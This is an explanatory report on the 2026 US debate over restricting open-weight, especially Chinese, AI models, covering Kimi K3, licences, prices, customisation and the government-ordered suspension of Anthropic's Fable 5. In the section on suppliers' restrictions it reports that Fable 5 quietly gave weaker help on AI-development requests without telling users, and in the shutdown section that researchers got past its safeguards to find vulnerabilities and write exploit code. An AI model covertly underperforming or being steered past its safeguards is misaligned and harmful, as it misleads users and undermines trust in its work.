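# The 2026 debate over restricting open-weight AI models

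## What open-weight models are and why a ban was discussed in 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The best-known models from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that people use them through a service and the weights stay private. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and within days there were reports that US officials were considering measures that could amount to a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

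### What a downloaded model allows

A language model predicts the next fragment of a text through a very long calculation. It turns the text into numbers and combines them with its weights, layer after layer, to produce the prediction. It writes a paragraph by repeating this process many times. The weights start as arbitrary values that produce gibberish. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, until they are good. The weights then stay fixed. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and the comparatively short program that does the calculation has a complete copy of the model.

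The files can be very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, and the programmer Willison (2026) gave its download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. So although anyone can download K3, running it takes the resources of a company or a well-funded laboratory.

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its questions and the model's answers stay in-house. The developer does not see them and cannot refuse requests or switch the model off. Researchers can record what happens inside the model as it answers, and can repeat a test a year later on the same weights. However, the weights are unlabelled numbers, so nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads source code.

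Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. An insurer might fine-tune a downloaded model on its past claims letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. US software firms already build on Chinese models. The Straits Times reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. People who alter a model can publish their version, which others can download and alter again.

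Users of a closed model can do none of this. They type into a website or have a program send requests to the developer, whose servers send back an answer. According to AI News, the weights never leave the vendor's infrastructure. The developer can log requests, add filters, replace the model with a newer one or close an account. K3 was also closed for its first eleven days. People could use it through Moonshot's service from 16 July, but no outsider could run, inspect or change it until the weights came out on 27 July.

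Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a hosting provider that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The US data company Databricks, for example, offers Kimi models under terms that let it suspend customers it reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. To the customer, this looks much like a closed model, except that other companies can sell access to the same model. On the day K3's weights appeared, Willison counted seven providers of the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot.

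### Open weights, open source and licences

Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with what others need to study, modify and rebuild it, though people often use the term for any model they can download. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires access to more than the weights. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and often the training code, so outsiders can modify the finished model but can't rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. Willison points out that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight" in its own materials. Journalists use the terms more loosely, and generally mean open-weight models when they write "Chinese open-source models".

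The licence determines what someone who holds the weights may legally do, and licences vary a good deal. Some of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the legal notices. Moonshot released its earlier model, Kimi K2, under the similarly permissive MIT licence, but added a requirement that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2".

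K3's licence terms, published on its download page (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*), keep a display rule and add a restriction on hosting. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected observes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, so most hosting providers need an agreement. Internal use is exempt, so a bank with billions in revenue can run K3 for its own staff without Moonshot's permission. These limits are legal rather than technical, so the model works equally well for someone who ignores them.

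### Kimi K3 and the reported plans for a ban

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, made it available through its own service the same day, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. By the company's figures, it was the largest open-weight model so far. The Next Web, in *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*, compared its 2.8 trillion parameters with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 1 trillion for Kimi K2. But size is a poor guide to ability, and K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description released with the weights. K3's test results drew more attention than its size.

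In its announcement, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and ahead of the other models it had tested. Its own table largely supports this. Of eight coding tests, K3 had the highest score on two, Fable 5 on four and GPT-5.6 Sol on two. K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly older Anthropic model, on all eight. K3 did less well on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5, 49.8 for Opus 4.8 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

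Some outside evidence also came on launch day from Arena, an evaluation company that has people compare models without knowing which is which. The US news outlet Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers in Arena's tests preferred K3 to every leading US model for coding the front end, the part of a program that users see. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking.

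These results should be read with caution because Moonshot ran many of the tests itself and did not run every model with the same supporting software. When Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, Opus 4.8 answered in its place. This affected 35% of the tasks on SWE-Marathon, one of the two coding tests that K3 led, and Moonshot acknowledged that it may have lowered Fable 5's score. Some scores also changed within days. On another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 led Fable 5 by 3.7 points in the announcement but by only 0.3 in the table released with the weights, where Fable 5's score was higher.

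Kimi K3 did less well in a government test of its cyber capabilities. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two state bodies that test AI models, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that the leading US models achieved full exploits on 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 achieved none. In a full exploit, an attacker gets a target to run code of the attacker's choosing. A model can evidently come close to the best in ordinary programming and remain well behind in the skills that most worry security officials.

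The price also drew attention, although accounts differ on how low it was. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $15 per million output tokens. The Just Security commentary *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes this as dramatically cheaper than comparable US models. Axios placed it closer to the prices of Anthropic's mid-range products, and well above the deeply discounted prices of Moonshot's earlier releases.

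On 20 July, four days after the announcement, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the US administration were reviving efforts to impose a de facto ban on Chinese models. Such a ban makes a model so difficult or risky to use that companies give it up, even though it is not formally forbidden. Officials had considered several such measures in 2025, from trade restrictions on Chinese AI laboratories to official security warnings, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them all. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 gave advocates of restriction a new argument.

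The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios' questions. It described renewed interest, but no draft had been published. One source expected a "slower and more durable" process rather than anything as abrupt as a ban. The process would consist of government purchasing rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure on US companies that use Chinese models.

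In the days that followed, officials publicly raised a narrower complaint about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A software company might put a hundred thousand customer questions to a large, expensive model, save the answers, and train a small model to give similar ones more cheaply. This requires the large model's answers but not its weights, so developers can distil closed models too. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could impose sanctions or use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which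 exports need a licence.

Moonshot denied the charge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Just Security quotes, also doubted it, arguing that the timing made it unlikely that learning from Fable 5 had any effect. His argument covers only Fable 5, so it doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older US models.

On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Three days after the letter was published, Moonshot released the weights as promised, and developers in the United States and elsewhere could copy and modify them (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A US measure could then still affect who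 used or hosted K3, but it could not stop the model from circulating. In mid-November US officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### Three positions

The industry letter, published in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that governments should not restrict open-weight models prematurely and should use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

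Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Under such a rule, a developer might have to withhold the weights of a model that tested as dangerous.

Yeni Şafak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* that Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees, want limits on Chinese models in particular, including a ban in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

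Critics and signatories of the industry letter agree on several points. Amodei, the letter's best-known critic, opposes a ban in his statement for Anthropic (2026), agrees with much of the letter, and describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He disagrees with the signatories about whether openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests, whereas the commentary in Just Security would keep such a model off the US market, whatever its origin. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

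OpenAI's position is even less clear. On 22 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but OpenAI also signed the letter. Commercial interests do not fully explain the parties' positions either. Developers of closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, while wider use of open models could raise sales of Nvidia's chips.

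Supporters of limits on Chinese models can also favor American open ones. The White House backed open-weight development the same week it threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. In a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, Garbarino and Moolenaar titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

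## The industry case: lower prices and more competition

Much of the case against restricting open-weight models is economic. Opponents of restrictions say these models make AI cheaper and stop a handful of companies from controlling the market. An association of startups made this case to the US government on 22 July 2026, and the coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft did so two days later.

### Two letters in one week

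Microsoft and Nvidia published the coalition's letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which runs the main site for downloading open-weight models. Microsoft then collected more signatures on its website. PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft stopped adding names after the total passed 270.

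OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models, were not among the first 25 signatories. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, both signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined.

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't say when a restriction would stop being premature, but they prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The economic argument comes first, but they also make arguments about security, customers' control over their AI and the legitimacy of ordinary distillation.

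The startups were more direct about China. The newly formed Little Tech Association wrote on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. It asked President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. The association's executive director, Harry Godfrey, wanted targeted safeguards, "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to buy from Anthropic. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

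### How open weights could lower costs

The argument starts with the cost of training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University estimates that the computing cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A startup that builds on published weights pays none of this, but one that buys access to a closed model pays a price that has to cover the developer's costs.

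Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, unless the licence forbids this. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on the marketplace OpenRouter. They found 16 hosting providers for the open model DeepSeek-V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for GPT-5. Five providers sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

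Nagle and Yue attribute most of this gap to competition between hosting providers. Their evidence is suggestive at best. Open models with more providers tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and some open models may be priced lower because they are smaller and cheaper to run. Published weights also don't always lead to price competition. Kimi K3's licence limits who can host it, and most of its first hosting providers charged Moonshot's own price.

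The signatories also argue that companies pay for more capability than they need. With a wide choice of models, a company could send hard problems to a frontier model and everything else to a small, cheap one. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes software that makes this choice automatically for each query. Using it cost 59% less than sending every query to the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher. The saving was between 50% and 73% on most groups of test queries, but only 26% on a set of difficult conversations, because the software sent many of those to expensive models.

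However, the cheapest model overall in that test was GPT-5-nano, a closed model from OpenAI. The open model Qwen-3.5-9B was cheaper on short queries but not on long ones. Companies can therefore match models to tasks using only closed models, although open-weight models give them more to choose from.

On some tasks, cheap open models also perform as well as any others. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on one benchmark and found that their scores varied far less than their costs. When models could exchange up to 300 messages, the highest score went to GLM-5.3-flash, an open model whose run cost $2. With a limit of 70 messages, Kimi K3 came first and its run cost $27, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error.

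### One firm's monthly bill

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer a million customer enquiries a month. For each one, the model reads 1,000 tokens of background and writes a 200-token answer. That makes 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. The table shows the monthly cost at the July 2026 list prices that Taboga compiled. The last column gives the cost of running each model through a fixed set of tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

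| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Firm's monthly bill | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10 / $50 | $20,000 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5 / $30 | $11,000 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3 / $15 | $6,000 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2 / $6 | $3,200 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $2,280 | $712 |

At these prices, Kimi K3 would cost the firm 45% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, whether it bought from Moonshot or from one of the hosting providers that charged the same. This assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text too. K3 writes a lot of reasoning, and it produced about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. On those tests K3 cost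 only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it took about twice as long to produce each token.

The cheapest model on the tests was Grok 4.5, a closed model from the US company xAI. It cost about a quarter as much as K3 and slightly less than GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Taboga describes both Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 as performing slightly below K3. So K3 is cheap only compared with the most capable closed models.

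Users can pay much less than list price. When a program sends the same text to a model repeatedly, as happens in a long conversation, providers keep the processed text in a cache and charge less for it. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build climate models, includes the bills for its runs through OpenRouter. Kimi K3 read 120.3 million tokens for $43.69, including output. Without the cache, the input alone would have cost $361 at list price.

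Subscriptions can make closed models much cheaper as well. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that its team paid $1,200 a month for six subscriptions. When the team paid by the token instead, one 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would have cost about $70,000. The team has begun testing open models, partly because it doubts that subscriptions will stay so cheap. For now, a firm whose staff can work within a subscription's limits may save little by switching to open models.

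### When running the model yourself pays

A firm can also rent chips and run an open model itself. Dario Amodei wrote in his statement for Anthropic that safe open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That compute is expensive for the largest models.

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a format that takes 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, so they need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format also stores scaling factors. K3 uses only a small part of this for any one token. It has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's description of the model. But all the weights have to be in memory at once, because the next token may need a different 16 experts.

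No single chip has nearly enough memory. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing capacity, notes that even eight chips with 192 gigabytes each have only about 1.5 terabytes in total. Eight of Nvidia's larger B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, have 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. A post on Hugging Face lists this as a workable setup.

Rental prices vary a good deal. At $5 an hour per chip, renting eight chips for 30 days would cost $28,800, almost five times the $6,000 that the firm would pay a hosting provider. Self-hosting would break even at about 4.8 million enquiries a month, or 5.8 billion tokens, if eight chips could handle that many. With 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends, the rent would be $230,400 and the break-even point about 38 million enquiries. Halving the chip price would halve the break-even point.

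In practice the threshold is probably higher. Rented chips cost the same whether or not anyone is using them, so a firm that receives most of its enquiries during office hours pays for idle chips at night. The firm also needs staff to keep the system running. Buying by the token becomes much cheaper when most of the input comes from a hosting provider's cache. In that case, $28,800 would pay for about 660 runs like the one in the climate test.

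Yotta Labs advises most teams to pay for K3 by the token and to self-host only smaller open models that they use heavily. Its advice against self-hosting K3 deserves some weight because the company would profit from renting out more chips if teams did the opposite.

### How widely people use open models

Most of the public data on use comes from OpenRouter, and it shows a rapid shift from closed to open-weight models. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens from May to September 2025 in Nagle and Yue's data. Taboga estimates that the share held by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% by the week beginning 20 July. The investor Tunguz put the share of open-weight models at 69% in June, so most of the shift came before Kimi K3. Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of tokens in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review.

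Closed models lost share in a fast-growing market. According to Taboga's figures, total use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, weekly use of the four US companies' closed models rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

Developers also appear to rely heavily on Chinese models. According to the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on them. But a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model, and an automated system can download the same files many times.

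OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles about 1% or less of paid access to language models. Its customers can change models easily, and many chose it for that reason. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, contracts that large companies sign directly with developers, and models that firms run on their own machines, so they don't show that open models do most of the world's AI work.

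Tokens also don't measure spending. In 2025 open models had about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 4% of its revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same platform, found that customers tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume tasks. Open models' share of revenue has probably risen since, but it is likely to remain well below their share of tokens.

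### What users save, and what they could save

Nagle and Yue also tried to estimate how much money users were wasting on closed models. For each week between June and August 2025, they looked at every closed model used on OpenRouter. Where an open model had a higher benchmark score and a lower price, they assumed that all of the closed model's users switched to it. Average prices would have fallen by about 71%, and average scores would have risen by 14%.

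The saving came to between 57% and 80% of spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and on how Nagle and Yue chose the replacement. To extend this to the whole market, they applied the median saving, 70.6%, to an estimated $35.1 billion of annual spending on access to models, which gave $24.8 billion in possible savings for 2025. Two other estimates of market size produced higher figures, up to $48.3 billion.

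The calculation accounts only for benchmark scores and prices, but a customer may prefer a closed model because it is more reliable, because its developer accepts legal liability, or because moving to another model would take months of work. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their figure as a measure of how much such factors are worth to users. They also note that some users could save money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, although the study appeared eight months before the letter.

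Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were actually saving their users, compared with buying the cheapest closed model of at least the same quality. They put the savings at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This range is closer to what a ban on all open models would have cost users in 2025 than the $24.8 billion is, because the $24.8 billion is money that users did not save. A ban on Chinese models alone would have cost them less.

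The figure is probably much higher now, because people use open models far more. It also omits the value of fine-tuning and any effect of open models on the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably stop closed developers from charging more, but their data can't show it. If they are right, a ban would also raise costs for people who have never used an open model.

In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* noted that research on the economic effects of advanced open-weight models was limited. Individual cases show that the savings can be large. Taboga mentions the startup Lindy, which reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

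Doshi's prediction that hundreds of companies would die instantly looks exaggerated, at least for companies that only buy tokens. A startup that lost access to GLM-5.2 could switch to Grok 4.5 at a similar cost, or to one of the open-weight models from OpenAI, Google or Nvidia. It would have to adapt and retest its software, and might get worse results on some tasks. A startup that had built its product on a modified Chinese model would be in more trouble, because it would have to redo the modifications on a different model.

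### Who gains from the competition

The signatories expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers. The evidence is clearest for the companies that host models, since sixteen of them could sell DeepSeek-V3. There are also signs of more competition among developers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open model that rivalled OpenAI's best at the time. OpenAI and Nvidia released their own open-weight models later that year, which Taboga sees as part of an attempt by established companies to profit from open models rather than lose customers to them.

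Financial markets reacted to Kimi K3 as though it threatened other Chinese developers more than American ones. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, fell 35%, and those in its rival MiniMax fell 17%. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 6.5%, and a thinly traded contract linked to Anthropic's future share price fell 1.8%. Taboga warns against reading too much into these figures, because companies were reporting earnings that week, chip shares were already falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran had escalated.

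Still, his explanation is plausible. Customers of the large US companies buy more than a model. They also get coding tools, technical support, legal guarantees and enough computing capacity to serve them, none of which comes with a set of weights. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits from one part of the industry to another rather than eliminate them.

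Some of those profits go to the letter's signatories. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) argues that every company in the debate has a business interest in preventing a ban. Nvidia would sell more chips, and other customers matter more to it now that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on its products. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, would benefit from lower prices. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini he would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. The signatories also include Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten, which make money by hosting open models.

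Developers of closed models have the opposite interest. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have interests on both sides. They sell computing power to people who run open models, but Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Google in Anthropic, and Amazon in both.

OpenAI's reasons for signing are less clear. Forlini suggests that the company may be worried about the government deciding which models it can sell. The US government had used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company had worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. If Forlini is right, OpenAI wanted to discourage government intervention in general, and its signature is weak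 evidence that open models are good for the economy.

The industry's argument also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. It found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must be expecting to profit later. With K3, Moonshot has already raised its prices and restricted hosting. If other developers do the same, open models will save their users less, even if no government restricts them.

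## The industry case: customisation and freedom from a single supplier

The signatories of the July letter also argue that open weights give customers control over the AI they rely on. A company that holds the weights can change the model, keep its data away from the developer and use the same version for as long as it likes. The argument gained force five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

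### What users can do with the weights

A hospital might want a model that turns doctors' notes into discharge summaries in its own format. It could fine-tune one on a few thousand pairs of notes and finished summaries.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many users train a small add-on instead. A common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed. Most of them are stored in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million weights. Training adds two thin matrices, B with 8,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,000 columns. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B hold 256,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. The hospital could keep one add-on for summaries and another for billing codes, but it would have to train new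 ones if it switched to a different model.

If the hospital does all this on its own machines, the patient records never leave the building. With a closed model, it has to accept the developer's terms on data, which can change. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

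The privacy advantage mostly depends on self-hosting, because a customer of a hosting provider still sends its data to another company. Few organisations can afford the chips to run a model as large as K3, so those that want to keep their data in-house will usually have to use a smaller, less capable model.

A downloaded model also stays the same until the user changes it. This matters to, for example, a bank that has spent months checking a model for errors before letting staff use it. Developers of closed models often let customers choose a version by date, but they eventually retire old versions and can change the filters around a model at any time.

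Suppliers can also restrict a model without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed in its technical documentation for Fable 5 that the model would recognise requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the person asking. Two days after the model's release, following an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

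A downloaded model may also have unwanted behaviours from its training, but its owner can look for them inside the model, for example by searching for a pattern that precedes wrong answers. Customers of a closed service see little more than its answers.

Finally, the owner can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices, changes its terms or goes out of business. Moonshot's restrictions on hosting K3 don't affect a company that already runs Kimi K2 under the older licence until it upgrades to K3. Legal 500 advises organisations not to assume that their approval of one version covers later ones.

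### Organisations that have built on open models

Anysphere built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, and public projects have also built on other developers' models. National Law Review reports that SEA-LION, Singapore's flagship model for Southeast Asian languages, switched to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates for step-by-step reasoning, is also based on Qwen.

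All three developers started from a capable model without paying for its initial training. Singapore's project also had some freedom from a single supplier, since it could replace the underlying model and keep its own language data.

It is harder to say whether customisation gave better results than a closed service would have. A fair test would compare the customised model with a closed one given the same data and carefully written instructions. A frontier model may then do better than a smaller fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning has a better chance of outperforming a closed model where general training data are scarce, as with Southeast Asian languages or a company's private code.

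### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

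The government issued the order in a letter that it did not publish. According to National Law Review, the letter required Anthropic to obtain export licences before offering the models to any foreign person. Anthropic complained that it gave no details of the security concern. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the rules were designed for discrete transfers, but the government was applying them to a service that runs continuously. According to Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5 replace la géopolitique*, the US government had never before forced a major company to withdraw a language model already in public use.

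Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code.

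Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Wired's sources, cited in Punto Informatico's *Leader politici vogliono usare i modelli di Anthropic*, gave a competing explanation. They said the government objected to Anthropic giving Mythos 5 to the South Korean operator SK Telecom, which the government believed had links to China. A spokesperson called that claim false.

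On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and soon afterwards on the large cloud platforms. In July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions set by the government, to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

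Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding, which would go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Within days some users complained of worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. These complaints alone are weak evidence, but they fit what Anthropic had said to expect.

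### The reaction abroad

G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains three days after the order. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned of damage to both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports his reasoning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

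Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation failed.

Other politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out the model when a foreign government turned it off. mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026) includes both reactions and a call from the Dutch politician Geert Wilders for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

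Few of these people asked for open weights. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced US models. The European Commission argued that restrictions should not discriminate against such partners, Euronews (2026) reported. France's advisory council on AI wanted European models, tax incentives to buy them and European control of computing power, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*. Open-weight models could serve as a starting point for that plan, but they are no substitute for the access the G7 was trying to restore. An organisation that wanted to use Mythos 5 to find holes in its own defences had no equivalent open model. Even Kimi K3, released a month later, achieved no full exploits in the government test of cyber skills.

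The practical damage was probably modest. The models had been out for three days when they became unavailable, so few customers are likely to have depended on them, and Opus 4.8 was still available. The precedent matters more. In February 2026 the president had already directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and a court did not block parts of the government's action until a month later. In June, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A customer could reasonably conclude that the risk applies to any leading US supplier.

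### What a closed service can match

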